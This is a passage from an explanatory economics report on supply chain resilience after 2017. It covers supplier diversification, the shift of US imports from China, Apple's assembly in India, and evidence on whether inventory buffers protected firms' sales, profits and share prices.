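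Firms with more exposed suppliers lost more suppliers and struggled to find new ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a firm's purchases by up to 34%. About four fifths of that fall came from broken supplier relationships and firms that stopped buying altogether. Firms with several suppliers of a product were more likely to drop one and generally did not replace it, which may not have hurt them because they still had the others.

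The exposed firms that stayed in business then bought from fewer suppliers. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure had about 3% fewer suppliers than its earlier average of 12, and its suppliers were about 7% larger. Among firms that had started with the most suppliers, the number fell by 5%. The largest supplier's share of spending rose slightly, from an average of 53%. In their October 2026 revision, Khanna and colleagues still find that exposed firms turned to larger and better-connected suppliers.

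The lockdown had forced many of these firms to look for new suppliers, but no tariff or subsidy pushed them toward bigger ones. A large supplier may well be less likely to fail than a small one, so each firm could have become safer even with fewer suppliers. But if many firms choose the same large supplier, its failure will stop all of them at once.

Risks from further up the chain were also substantial in the Indian records. Where a firm bought only within the state, Khanna and colleagues could trace its suppliers' suppliers as well. A one-point rise in the exposure of direct suppliers reduced a firm's purchases by about 6%, and a one-point rise in the exposure of those suppliers' own suppliers reduced them by a further 4.5%. Two suppliers in different districts would not have protected a firm well if both bought from the same red zone.

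### The shift in American imports

Far more production moved after 2017 than these supplier counts suggest. China's share of American goods imports fell from 21.6% in 2017 to 16.5% in 2022, according to *Global Supply Chains* (Alfaro and Chor, 2023). *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* (Alfaro and Chor, 2025) reports that the share was down to 13% by 2024 and about 9% by July 2025, roughly its level in 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization. *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that Vietnam and Mexico each gained more than three percentage points between 2017 and 2025.

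Most of the business went to countries that already sold a great deal to the United States. Only one country, the Netherlands, was new to the top 20 sources of American imports. Total imports kept growing, so the United States was not cutting itself off from foreign suppliers in general.

These trade statistics do not distinguish redundancy from relocation. Suppose 100 importers each buy 1,000 lamps a year from China. If 50 of them switch entirely to Vietnam, China's share of the lamps falls to half and no importer has a backup. China's share would also fall to half if all 100 split their orders equally between the two countries, but then every importer would have a backup.

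In explaining the decline in China's share of US imports, Alfaro and Chor separate products the United States stopped importing from China from those it kept importing in smaller amounts. Smaller amounts accounted for more than 97% of the decline between 2021 and 2024. Somebody in the United States was therefore still buying nearly every product from China, so an importer that had left could probably find a Chinese factory to return to. It would still need to test that factory's parts and might have to wait behind existing customers.

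Tariffs started most of this movement. The 2018–2019 US tariffs added about 20 percentage points to the duty on a typical Chinese product, and China's share of US imports of such a product later fell by about five points. Alfaro and Chor concluded in 2023 that deliberate government policy largely caused the shift. Vietnam and Mexico gained more in the products on which the United States had put higher tariffs.

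Later evidence is more consistent with firms moving by choice. The size of the tariff on a product helps predict how much share China lost between 2017 and 2020, but not between 2021 and 2024. Laptops and mobile phones accounted for some of the largest shifts out of China, although the 2018–2019 tariffs did not apply to them. Their makers may have been paying tariffs on other goods, expecting tariffs on phones and laptops next, or trying to depend less on China after the pandemic. Trade data cannot separate these motives, and a company that moves because it expects a tariff is still protecting its profit.

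Alfaro and Chor estimate that when China's share of imports of a product fell by five percentage points, the price of that product rose by 9.8% if it came from Vietnam and 3.2% if it came from Mexico. They calculated prices by dividing the value of imports by the quantity, so some of the rise could reflect a move to more expensive models.

The new suppliers often depend on China too. China provided 26% of Vietnam's imports in 2010 and about 40% in 2022, including many electronic components. Its share of Mexico's imports rose from 15% to 20% over the same period. An importer that buys from both China and Vietnam could therefore have two suppliers that rely on the same source of parts. However, Alfaro and Chor's 2025 work cites evidence that a significant part of the value of Vietnam's exports to the United States comes from Vietnam itself, so the country is doing more than relabeling Chinese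 goods.

The strongest sign that firms have usable backup suppliers is how fast US imports shifted in 2025. After President Trump announced new tariffs in April, China's share fell by about four percentage points by July, a faster response than in 2018–2019, even though some of the tariffs had not yet taken effect. Alfaro and Chor infer that firms had already paid to find and plan other sources and could switch to them quickly. But many importers had rushed goods in before the tariffs, so some may have stopped ordering from China for a few months and sold what they had. The data end too early to show how much of the fall was temporary.

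### Apple's assembly in India

Apple's contract manufacturers began making iPhones in India in 2017. India was set to make 26% of the world's iPhones in 2026, up from 6% four years earlier (Counterpoint Research figures in Deccan Chronicle, *India Proposes Extending Tax Breaks For Contract Manufacturing*, 2026). Its factories produced around 55 million iPhones in the 12 months to March 2026 (Business Today, *Apple's India play explained*, 2026). An Indian official expects India's share to reach 30–35% within five years (Kanchwala, *Apple To Raise India's iPhone Production Share To 30-35% Within Five Years*).

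Apple's expansion in India gave it redundancy in iPhone assembly because it kept its Chinese factories. If an epidemic or a strike shuts one Chinese plant, Indian plants can make up some of the loss, but they could not replace China's whole output. If India makes 26 of every 100 iPhones and could raise its output by a fifth in an emergency, it would make about 31.

Assembly is also only a small part of what goes into making a phone, as Business Today's *India assembles 1 in 4 iPhones* (2026) points out. Components are the expensive part, and China remains a major source of them for factories in both countries. If China stopped exporting a component that only it makes, as it did with Nexperia's chips, Apple could lose production in India too. Assembling phones in India therefore protects Apple better against trouble at a Chinese assembly plant or an American tariff on Chinese phones than against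 a break with China as a whole.

India has paid for some of this protection. Business Today's *Ahead of Apple’s September 9 event, seven verified facts* (2026) credits the growth to Indian production subsidies, a growing number of suppliers and demand from the United States. Mendes (2026) reports in *iPhone manufacturing in India gets a tariff boost* that India also removed import duties on some phone parts in July 2026. The rates had been 7.5% and 5%, according to TechNews' *再逼蘋果擴大 iPhone 在地生產，印度取消部分電子零件進口關稅* (2026). If each iPhone contained $100 of parts that had carried the higher rate, removing the duty would save $7.50 a phone, or more than $400m a year on 55 million phones.

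India's government has since proposed longer tax breaks for contract manufacturing and started a new phone scheme worth 625 billion rupees. The scheme shifts the focus from assembling foreign brands to building up Indian ones, according to The Week's *From Apple’s factory floor to indigenous smartphone manufacturing hub* (2026). Mukherjee (2026) asks in *Apple’s iPhone factories won’t make India the next China* whether India's progress has been worth the cost to its taxpayers.

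Nobody outside Apple knows whether an iPhone costs more to make in India than in China after these subsidies, or how much more, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apple has given up any profit. Apple had several commercial reasons to expand in India even if it put no value on a backup. The first factory opened before the American tariffs and the pandemic, so fear of disruption cannot have been the only motive.

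### How much redundancy firms added

Firms appear to have added a modest number of backup suppliers, mostly where they saw a specific threat. The 3.6% increase that Ersahin and colleagues found is the only estimate here of suppliers added and kept, and it ends in 2020, before most companies had promised to diversify. The import figures continue to 2025 but do not identify the buyers. Many firms could therefore have approved second suppliers after 2020 without the change showing up in either dataset.

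To know how safe a firm is, an analyst would need to know which suppliers can make each part, how far each could raise its output, and where they all buy their materials. A count of suppliers does not provide this information. Companies seldom publish it, and some do not know it themselves.

A crisis can partly reveal how prepared a firm is, as the Nexperia stoppage did for Denso and Honda. Both had been through the 2021 chip shortage, but their supplier lists probably would not have shown which of them was ready for another shortage.

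## Whether buffers protected sales and profits

Denso and Honda differed in many ways besides their buffers, so their experience in 2025 cannot show how much a buffer is worth in general. Studies of larger groups of firms have conflicting results. French importers with plenty of stock kept up their exports when Chinese factories shut in early 2020, but a study of manufacturers' profits through the pandemic found no benefit from extra stock. The most likely explanation is that stock protects a firm's sales for a few weeks if it includes the input that runs short, and that a firm's total stock is a poor measure of whether it holds that input.

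### French firms and the Chinese lockdown

China locked down Hubei province on January 23, 2020, and factories stayed shut after the New Year holiday. Most other countries took similar measures four or five weeks later. So for about a month, French firms that bought parts and materials from China had a supply problem that other French importers did not.

Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and Mejean (2021), in *Supply shocks in supply chains*, used this gap to measure what a shortage of inputs does to a firm. Customs records gave them about 33,500 French firms that both imported inputs and exported goods, of which some 14,900 bought from China. They followed each firm's monthly imports and exports from September 2019 to June 2020 and took its domestic sales from its VAT returns. Their main equation, in simplified form, is:

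log of sales = firm effect + month effect + γ × (buys from China × after January 2020)

- The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms. Those that bought from China were about three times as large as the others.
- The month effect removes whatever affected all the firms alike in a given month.
- γ is the extra change in sales at firms that bought from China. For small changes it is close to a percentage.

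Imports fell by about 7% more at firms that bought from China than at the others. A later paper by the same economists, *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024), puts these firms' total fall in imports at 23.1%, 7.4 percentage points more than at the comparison firms. Their exports fell by 4.8% more than the comparison firms' exports, and their domestic sales by 5.7% more (5.5% in the 2023 version of the paper). The gap reached 15% for exports and 12% for domestic sales in April, and had closed by June. The firms responded mostly by dropping some products and no longer serving some countries, and they did not raise their export prices.

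The quarter of firms that relied most on Chinese inputs lost no more exports than the rest, which suggests that even a few missing parts can hold up production. Martin and colleagues repeated the comparison for the previous year and for firms that bought from the United States, where production was still normal in early 2020, and found no similar drop in either case. The true effect was probably larger than their estimate, because some of the comparison firms' suppliers also depended on China.

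Martin and colleagues then divided the firms by how much stock they held in 2018, the latest year with accounts. High-stock firms were those whose ratio of stock to yearly sales was in the top fifth of their industry. Imports fell by similar amounts in both groups, as one would expect, since holding stock in France does not restore production in China. But high-stock firms that bought from China had no significant drop in exports compared with high-stock firms that did not. The firms with less stock accounted for the decline. When Martin and colleagues instead used a cutoff of 45 days of sales, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but weaker.

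The accounts were more than a year old by the lockdown, and they do not separate materials from finished goods. Some firms may have kept exporting because they had unsold products to ship, not because they had Chinese parts in reserve.

### What the protection was worth

Martin and colleagues measured sales, so they can't show whether the stock was worth its cost. A rough calculation from their averages suggests the answer depends heavily on what the firm stocks. The average firm that bought from China had yearly sales of about €123m and imported €10.4m of inputs. At the average rate of loss, five months of disruption cost it about €2.8m of sales, or €0.85m of gross profit if its gross margin is 30%.

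| Extra stock | Value | Yearly cost at 20% | Breaks even if such a shock comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of sales, spread over all goods | €10.1m | €2.0m | every 5 months |
| One month of imported inputs | €0.87m | €0.17m | every 5 years |

Both rows assume that the stock prevents the whole loss. For imported inputs, a month's supply should be more than enough on average, because the extra fall in imports over the five months was only about 11 days' worth. A firm that held more of everything would have protected its sales but still lost money, while one that stocked only its imported inputs might have gained overall. Toyota took the second approach when it stockpiled chips and kept little else.

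### Buying from more than one country

Geographic diversification did not help the French firms. Martin and colleagues counted a firm as diversified if it already imported its main Chinese inputs from at least one other country. Slightly more than 40% of the firms that bought from China were diversified, and their imports and exports fell as much as the other firms' did.

One reason may be that the other country was not supplying the same part. The three economists explain in a VoxEU article that a firm may buy two products with the same customs code for different production lines and be unable to substitute one for the other. Diversification did seem to reduce the loss for standardized inputs, but the evidence is weaker because so few firms bought these from several countries.

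Firms that had bought from only one country also started buying from others after the lockdown began, while the number of source countries fell for firms that had been diversified. Some single-country firms may have gone without a backup because they knew the input was easy to find elsewhere. About 5% of the firms bought inputs for which China accounts for more than 60% of world exports, and their exports fell much further. The existence of another source therefore mattered, but whether the firm was already using one made no measurable difference.

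These results do not show that second suppliers are useless, because customs records identify countries, not whether a firm had another approved supplier of the same part with capacity to spare. Denso could replace most of its Nexperia chips because they were general-purpose products, which fits the French result for standardized inputs.

### Profits and planning software

*Inventory and Supply Chain Planning Systems as Drivers of Supply Chain Resilience* (Swink, Kovach and Roh, 2025) looks at profits instead of sales. It compares manufacturers by how much stock they had held before the pandemic and by how much they had used supply chain planning software. This software combines a firm's forecasts, orders, stock and capacity, so planners can see what a late shipment will affect and try alternatives. The study measures how badly the pandemic affected each firm's profit and how long the firm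 took to recover.

In several tests, Swink and colleagues found no evidence that extra inventory had made firms more resilient, even in industries where demand rose. Software users suffered smaller financial losses and recovered faster than their peers. Both results held when the researchers changed the period and how they matched firms.

The result for inventory is more striking than it may look, because comparing changes in profit can make extra stock seem more profitable than it is. If a firm pays $2m a year to hold extra stock both before and during a crisis, that cost hardly affects the change in its profit. The comparison therefore includes the losses that the stock prevents but leaves out most of its cost.

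Swink and colleagues worked with a leading vendor of planning software and interviewed its managers and customers. The vendor was probably Kinaxis, a Canadian company whose customers Swink had already studied. In a 2023 brief, Kinaxis describes that earlier analysis as voluntary and independent. The analysis compared 48 listed North American companies that used the software with a control group of 644 firms. During the pandemic, the users' revenue rose by 3.6% while the control group's fell by 5.8%, and the users' inventory grew by 6.7% while the control group's grew by 13.4%. According to a Kinaxis web page, the users' return on assets, which is profit as a share of everything a company owns, was better by a cumulative 7.7 percentage points over three years, or $770m for a company with $10bn of assets. Kinaxis' *Digital investments correlate to financial success* (2021) reported a gap of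 more than two percentage points in return on sales for the first three quarters of 2020.

These figures come from marketing material and are only a rough guide to the size of the effects in the 2025 paper. A nine-point gap in revenue is a lot to attribute to planning software, because a company's sales in 2020 depended so much on what it made. Kinaxis's three-year period also starts in the third quarter of 2019, so some of the advantage in return on assets may have come before the pandemic. Planners often override the software's recommendations, so a company that owned it did not necessarily follow them.

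Kinaxis had an interest in both 2025 results because it promotes its software partly as a way to reduce inventory. This doesn't make either result wrong, and other research is consistent with them. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Short-term, agile planning proved to be best approach* describes a study that found quick changes to plans helped manufacturers more during the pandemic than physical measures such as added capacity.

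### How Chinese manufacturers rated themselves

Yu, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *What are the right configurations of just-in-time and just-in-case*, surveyed managers at 207 Chinese manufacturers between July and November 2022. The managers reported their firms' just-in-time practices, their "just-in-case" practices, such as extra stock and alternative suppliers, and how severe their disruptions had been. They also rated their firms' quality, flexibility, cost and delivery against those of their main competitors. All answers were on seven-point scales.

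Firms that made more use of either just-in-case or just-in-time practices rated their performance more highly. A firm one standard deviation above average in just-in-case practices rated its performance about 0.51 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.25 for just-in-time. Just-in-case practices also made more difference where disruptions were worse.

Yu and colleagues found that each approach added less when a firm already did a lot of the other. The interaction term in their equation, which is negative when this happens, was −0.30 for the whole sample and −0.53 among firms with severe supply disruptions. Among firms with mild disruptions, it was small or indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this pattern to the two approaches interfering with each other. For example, a backup supplier may be unable to make the small, exactly timed deliveries that a just-in-time factory needs.

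Their advice to managers is not entirely consistent. They conclude that adding just-in-case practices in a severe disruption works only for firms that make little use of just-in-time, but they also tell managers to keep just-in-time while adding buffers. They suggest running the two separately, much as Toyota does with its chips. The negative interaction may also come partly from the rating scale, because a firm that already rates its performance at six out of seven cannot report much improvement.

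Managers who think well of their company may rate it highly on everything. Yu and colleagues tested for this and did not find a serious problem, but their evidence is still opinion collected at a single point in time. They acknowledge that just-in-case practices might cost enough to reduce a firm's profit even while its operations improve. If so, their results and those of Swink and colleagues could both be right.

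### Why the results differ

A firm's total stock is a poor guide to whether it has the part that runs short. Browning and DeTreville (2023), in *Does Supply Chain Resilience Demand Alternatives to Lean?*, point out that if a firm's stock doesn't include the right product, its customers have to wait as if it had none. Stock appears more useful when researchers look at the scarce input itself. Pichler and colleagues, cited in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026), found that managing natural gas stocks was central to limiting lost output in Austria and Germany during the Russian gas crisis of 2022.

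Martin and colleagues also measured total stock, but found a benefit. The Chinese lockdown interrupted many inputs at once, so a firm that held a lot of everything probably had some of what it needed. Later shortages were often of particular parts, such as chips, which general stock was less likely to include.

The French shortage was also brief. Thirty days' stock of an input covers a 20% shortfall for five months, the length of the French comparison, but the pandemic disrupted supplies for much longer. Martin and colleagues note that stocks in French manufacturing were at a historic low in 2021, after 18 months of the crisis. A firm that entered 2020 with an extra month of stock may have used it up by then and been no better off than its competitors.

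Many manufacturers lost customers as well as supplies in 2020, and holding more stock does not protect a firm against lost customers. Browning and DeTreville describe an earlier study by Swink of more than 1,800 listed firms around the 2008–2009 recession, in which the resilient firms were lean and kept cutting their inventory. They object that some of these firms only survived and were not positioned to do well afterwards. Weak demand cannot fully explain the 2025 result, because extra stock did not appear to help in industries with rising demand either.

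Swink and colleagues may also have missed a real benefit. In the French example, stock could have saved gross profit equal to about 0.7% of a year's sales. An effect of that size is hard to detect because profits rose and fell by much more in 2020 for reasons unrelated to supply.

### When high stock is a sign of bad management

Some firms with a lot of stock did not choose to hold it. Browning and DeTreville observe that inventory often builds up in a factory because one step is slower than another, and that such stock does not protect the firm from disruptions. Other firms have warehouses full of goods because they misjudged demand, as Target did. In company accounts, this stock looks the same as a deliberate buffer.

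Comparing firms only by how much stock they hold could hide a real benefit. Suppose 100 manufacturers hold a lot of stock. Half hold it on purpose and lose 2% of their sales in a crisis. The other half hold it because they plan badly, and they lose 12%. The average loss is 7%. If firms with little stock also lose 7%, a researcher who compares them with the 100 manufacturers will find that stock made no difference, though it may have saved the careful firms five percentage points of sales.

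The bias can also make stock look more protective than it is. A cautious firm may hold more stock, approve second suppliers and keep more cash, and a researcher who sees only the stock will credit it with the effect of all three. Similarly, a company that buys an expensive planning system and trains people to use it may already be better run than its competitors. Researchers can match firms on things they can measure, such as size or past profit, but accounts do not record how good the managers are or why they hold stock.

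The French comparison deals with part of this problem. Martin and colleagues compared high-stock firms that bought from China with high-stock firms that did not. If high-stock firms were generally worse run, both groups should have suffered from it. But the high-stock firms that bought from China may have shipped their goods differently from the low-stock ones. Firms that use sea freight tend to need more stock than firms that use air freight, and they also had shipments on the water when the factories shut. Imports by sea fell about a month later than imports by air. This delay may explain some of the protection that appears to come from stock.

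### What a decisive study would measure

For each part, researchers would need to know how much stock a firm had on the day deliveries stopped, how long a replacement would take to arrive, and whether another approved supplier could make more. They could then compare the firm's stock with the shortage it faced, and see whether stock and second suppliers work better together or can replace each other.

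Researchers would also need differences in stock that have nothing to do with how well a firm is run. Delivery dates could provide them. Suppose two firms order the same part every two months. One receives a delivery the week before the supplier's factory closes, and the other was due one the week after. By luck, the first starts the shortage with nearly two months more stock. Customs records can show when such shipments arrived, but researchers would have to get the stock figures from the firms. A company with many plants could also choose at random which of them hold a larger reserve, though it might wait years before a disruption tested whether this helped.

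The study would also have to follow profits through years without disruptions, since firms bear most of a buffer's cost then. To find out whether any firm had given up profit for safety, researchers would also need the estimates its managers made when they bought the stock.

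## How investors priced inventories and disruptions

A manager who expects investors to value a buffer has a reason to keep it, even if it adds little to measured profit. There is good evidence that investors mark down firms that suffer disruptions, and some evidence that they mark down firms with slack (spare stock, capacity or cash) by less. There is almost no evidence that they pay more for slack in years without disruptions.

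### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moves when news comes out, beyond what the market's own movement would predict. A single case, such as the 25% fall in Target's shares or the 8.4% rise in SIG's, mixes several pieces of news, so researchers average over many firms. For each share and each day, they calculate:

Abnormal return = r − (α + β × m)

- r is the share's return that day.
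- m is the return of the market index that day.
- α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate them from an earlier period, often 200 trading days that end about two weeks before the news.

Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%. The share should rise by 1.2%, so if it falls by 2%, its abnormal return is −3.2%. Researchers average the abnormal returns of all the firms for each day, then add up the averages over the days around the news, usually two or three days. They then check whether the total is larger than ordinary daily swings in the average could explain.

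An event study measures how much investors revalued a firm after a disruption. This change in value may differ from the disruption's eventual cost. The method also needs a dated event, such as a plant closure. A firm that keeps a reserve of chips through a quiet year announces nothing, so event studies are much better at measuring how investors punish disruptions than how they reward buffers.

### What a disruption costs shareholders

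*Effects of supply chain disruptions due to COVID-19 on shareholder value* (Choudhury, Kim and Ramkumar, 2022) examines 206 disruptions that news reports linked to the pandemic between January 2020 and November 2021, involving 145 listed firms based in 21 countries. The firms' shares lost an average of 2.16% over the day of the news and the day after. The median loss was 1.10%, and more than a third of the shares did not fall.

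The same kind of search for 2018 and 2019 turned up 88 disruptions with an average loss of 1.64%, and chance could explain the difference from the pandemic loss. Choudhury and colleagues had expected the pandemic to make losses worse. They suggest that with so much bad news at once, investors could not tell which firms were in real trouble. A simpler explanation may be that the method subtracts the market's movement, so it leaves out any damage the pandemic did to all firms alike.

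Supply problems cost shareholders 2.64% on average, while demand problems cost them 0.43%, too little to distinguish from zero. Manufacturing delays caused the largest losses, at 5.45%, though there were only 18 of them. Retailers facing panic buying gained about 1%.

Part of the loss may have been temporary. Choudhury and colleagues report daily averages for the next four trading days that add up to a gain of 1.37%, well over half the original fall.

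Twelve earlier studies found average losses from 0.61% to 10.28%. The highest figure comes from 519 American disruptions between 1989 and 2000, and most recent estimates are between 1% and 4%. Estimates may have fallen partly because firms now disclose more. A study covering 1998 to 2011 found a loss of 7.5% before a new American rule required companies to report important changes quickly, and 2.9% afterwards. The rule probably brought smaller problems into the sample.

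Losses look far larger over longer periods. Vinod Singhal and Kevin Hendricks, who did much of the early research, found that shares of disrupted firms returned 33% to 40% less than their industry over three years, according to MHL News' *When good supply chains go bad*. But the three years begin a year before the announcement, and the firms' operating income fell by an average of 107% in that first year. Either the disruptions began well before the firms announced them, or many of the firms were already in trouble for other reasons. If they were already in trouble, the three-year figure includes losses that the disruptions did not cause.

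### Whether slack softened the fall

The main early evidence on slack comes from Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang, in *The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness*. They studied 307 disruptions that listed firms announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less at firms with more slack in their supply chains. Being in several lines of business made no significant difference.

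Slack can reduce the fall in a firm's share price during a disruption and still cost more than it saves. Suppose a firm worth $1bn would lose 3% of its value in a disruption without slack and 1% with it. The slack saves shareholders $20m each time. If a disruption comes once in ten years, the saving averages $2m a year, enough to cover the carrying cost of $10m of stock at 20% a year. A firm that held $50m of extra stock to get the same protection would spend $10m a year to save its shareholders $2m.

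The sample may also understate the value of slack. A firm with enough stock to keep running after a fire at its supplier's plant may have nothing to announce, so it never enters a study of announced disruptions. Most of the buffers that such a study does include failed at least in part.

*The impact of governmental COVID-19 measures on manufacturers* is a more recent event study of 1,357 Chinese manufacturers, covering the time when China adopted its highest level of emergency response to Covid. Their abnormal returns were positive on average but lower at labor-intensive firms, which depended on people being able to come to work. Financial and inventory slack both helped. A share can have a positive abnormal return even if its price falls, as long as it does better than the market's movement would predict.

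### American inventories in 2020

In the United States, investors at first treated inventory as a burden. In *The role of inventory in firm resilience to the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dodd and Liao (2024) followed 3,429 listed American firms through 2020, excluding financial, real estate and utility companies. They measured each firm's 2019 inventory as a share of its total assets (9% on average) and compared daily share returns with the growth of Covid cases in the firm's home state.

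Between January and April 2020, when COVID-19 cases grew at their average rate, a firm's shares lost an extra 0.024% a day if its inventory was one standard deviation higher (about 13 percentage points of assets), or about 2% over the four months. A separate estimate from the same study, based on abnormal returns for the whole period, implies a loss of 2.6%.

The penalty came mainly from finished goods, and it was significant only in the industries whose sales had fallen most. Investors apparently worried that these goods would not sell. Dodd and Liao found the same pattern after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when demand also fell.

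Investors did not measurably penalize inventory at firms that bought from China, about a third of the sample. Dodd and Liao conclude that its protection against supply shortages offset the harm from weak demand. This would fit the French evidence that well-stocked importers kept up their exports in the same months. However, the American estimate for these firms is too imprecise to rule out the same penalty that other firms suffered.

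The relationship between inventories and returns reversed in May 2020, when sales and commodity prices began to recover while supply problems spread. Dodd and Liao write that one standard deviation more inventory raised returns by about 0.062% a day compared with January to April, but the coefficient in their results table implies a smaller gain of 0.039%.

Much of that gain is the end of the earlier penalty. If firms with more inventory had been losing an extra 0.024% a day, an improvement of 0.039% leaves them gaining an extra 0.015% a day. Over the last eight months of 2020, this comes to about 2.5%, roughly what they had lost in the first four. If they had gained the full 0.039% a day, they would have ended the year 4% or 5% ahead.

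Dodd and Liao attribute the reversal largely to protection from supply disruptions. Inventory helped more at firms whose annual reports mentioned "supply chain" more often than the median, but the difference is well within the margin of error. A recovery in demand could also explain the reversal, since goods that looked unsellable in March were selling again by summer. When Dodd and Liao separated the industries hit hard by the crisis from the rest, inventory had no significant effect in either group. The overall result may therefore come partly from hard-hit industries that held more inventory and recovered faster.

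*The COVID-19 pandemic and shareholder value* (Klöckner, Schmidt and Wagner, 2023), a larger study of the first months of 2020, gives no support to slack either. It examined 1,719 American and 2,313 Chinese firms, whose shares lost an average of 2.27% in the first month of the pandemic and 16.67% over three months. Losses were smaller for firms with fewer physical assets, firms that made more of their own inputs, and firms with shorter trade cycles, which usually means less money tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills. Making inputs in-house can protect a firm from its suppliers' troubles, so investors may have valued some kinds of protection while they marked down inventory.

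### Concentrated suppliers and new ones

Investors also took account of how much a firm depended on a few suppliers, at least for a time. The Chinese stock market closed for the New Year holiday the day after the Wuhan lockdown began. When it reopened on February 3, 2020, investors could react to more than a week of bad news at once. *Does supplier concentration matter to investors during the COVID-19 crisis* (Cheng, Poon and colleagues, 2022) used this moment to study 1,965 Chinese firms. The firms' shares fell by an average of 12.2% over the three trading days from January 23 to February 4.

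Chinese listed firms have to disclose how much they buy from their five largest suppliers. Cheng and colleagues squared each supplier's share of a firm's purchases and summed the squares. A firm that buys 20% of its supplies from each of five suppliers scores 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, while one that buys 4% from each scores 0.008. Their estimates imply that the first firm's abnormal return over those three days was about 0.8 percentage points lower than the second's. By the end of June, the gap had grown to about 2 points.

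The effect was small compared with the general fall, and it appeared only among firms headquartered in the hardest-hit provinces. Like other counts of suppliers, the measure does not show whether a firm has a second source for any part.

*The bright side of supplier concentration* reports that the discount ended when China announced that it would reopen, and investors raised the valuations of firms with concentrated suppliers. Investors seem to have treated reliance on a few suppliers as a danger while lockdowns threatened deliveries and as an advantage once that threat had passed. A firm that spread its purchases across more suppliers to please investors in 2020 could have found that they favored concentration by the reopening.

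In the 206 disruptions that Choudhury and colleagues studied, the number of customers a firm had mattered more than the number of suppliers. Firms with many customers lost 1.12%, while firms with few lost 3.04%. Firms with many suppliers lost 1.38% and firms with few lost 2.29%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Investors have reacted little when large American companies take on new suppliers. In *Supply chain dynamics after the COVID-19 pandemic and stock market performance*, Gibilaro and Mattarocci (2022) tracked new suppliers and customers at 100 of the largest American companies from 2012 to 2021. Across the decade, a company's abnormal return averaged −0.03% over the day a new supplier joined and the day after. The average was −0.28% in 2020 and zero in 2021, when these companies added more suppliers and customers than in any other year of the study.

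Gibilaro and Mattarocci attribute the negative reaction in 2020 to companies mostly replacing partners that had defaulted. But the reaction in 2018 was worse, at −0.49%, so the pandemic may have had little to do with it. Investors did react badly in 2020 to new partners without a credit rating, and the company's shares had fallen 1.53% five days after the change. The data do not distinguish backup suppliers from replacements, so they cannot show how investors value a second source.

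### Slack in calm years

Dodd and Liao come closest to testing whether investors care about slack when there is no disruption. They repeated their analysis of early 2020 on ordinary years and found no penalty for holding inventory. In their main results, inventory also had no significant effect on returns independent of the spread of Covid. Investors seem to have been indifferent to inventory in normal times.

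Returns, however, are a poor measure of whether investors value buffers. If investors valued a buffer, they would pay more for the share as soon as they learned about it. The share would then rise no faster than others, and might rise more slowly, because investors accept a lower return on a safer share. Researchers would have to compare share prices relative to profits at firms that differ only in their buffers, and none of these studies does so.

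The most favorable result has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues report that from 2017 to 2019 a portfolio of Chinese firms with less concentrated suppliers outperformed one with more concentrated suppliers by 19.2 percentage points. They present this as a sign that diversified firms earn investors more in normal times. But 14.3 points of the gap came from 2017 alone, and the gap narrowed in 2018. In their regressions, which control for firm size and debt, supplier concentration had no clear effect on returns in 2019.

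Investors punish firms that admit to holding inventory they do not need. In *Demand-Supply Mismatches and Stock Market Reaction*, Hendricks and Singhal (2009) found that share prices fell significantly after 276 announcements of excess inventory between 1990 and 2002. These firms had misjudged demand, as Target did, so the result does not show that investors dislike deliberate buffers.

Investors cannot tell from a firm's accounts whether its extra inventory is a deliberate buffer or unwanted stock. A firm that builds a buffer therefore has to explain it, as SIG did, and investors have to believe the explanation. Toyota largely avoids this problem because its suppliers hold the chips.

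Most of the pandemic studies stop in 2020 or 2021, when nearly every firm faced shortages. They cannot show how investors treated firms that kept their buffers after deliveries returned to normal, which is when a buffer is hardest to justify.

### Quarterly targets and managers' pay

MHL News reports Singhal's view that too much emphasis on cutting costs had removed too much slack from supply chains. Managers' pay may be part of the reason, though this argument rests more on incentives than on direct evidence.

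Suppose a firm expects free cash flow of $105m this year, and its managers earn a bonus if the figure reaches $100m. They consider buying $20m of extra parts. The parts would cost $4m a year to hold, but would save $6m a year on average by preventing a stoppage that has a 10% chance each year. Shareholders would gain, but the managers would lose their bonus because the purchase would reduce this year's free cash flow to $85m. Free cash flow falls by the full purchase price, even though the firm still owns the parts.

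A modest inventory buffer can look alarming because buying it reduces free cash flow. SIG's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 would have been positive without its spending on inventory, and most of that spending was probably seasonal.

The incentive is even stronger when the firm already has the parts. Managers can add $20m to cash flow by using them up without replacing them, and there is a 90% chance that no stoppage will expose the decision that year. A manager who expects to leave in three years has a 73% chance of leaving before a stoppage happens. Ballé warns about firms that cut stock sharply at year's end, which suggests that some time their reductions to the accounts, since a factory needs as many parts on December 31 as on any other day.

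In the example, managers with quarterly profit targets would see storage, insurance and interest reduce profit by up to $1m each quarter, usually with no visible benefit. Buying the parts would not reduce profit at once, because the firm records their cost only when it sells the finished product.

A profit target can even encourage a manufacturer to build up finished goods. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10m a year and sells a million units. If it makes exactly that many, each unit carries $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 1.1 million, each carries $9.09, and the firm records about $0.9m of fixed cost as inventory instead of as an expense that year. Reported profit rises by that amount without any extra sales. But finished goods do little to restart an assembly line that lacks a part, and they were the kind of inventory that investors marked down in early 2020.

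A board could exclude an agreed reserve of critical parts from the cash-flow target, or pay part of the bonus several years later. Researchers could test whether bonus plans affect inventories by checking whether firms that add cash flow to their plans then reduce their inventories of critical parts more than similar firms do. If so, some firms lack buffers that would have made money for their shareholders, and low inventories at such a firm would not show that its owners had refused to pay for safety.

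## Why competing firms may hold too little slack

Managers who act entirely for their shareholders may still hold less slack than would be best for everyone. A stoppage also hurts a firm's customers, and a profit-seeking firm counts that harm only to the extent that it loses business as a result. Economists have built several models of this problem. In most, firms protect themselves too little, but the result depends on the assumptions, and in some they protect themselves too much.

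### What lean firms gain and what the economy risks

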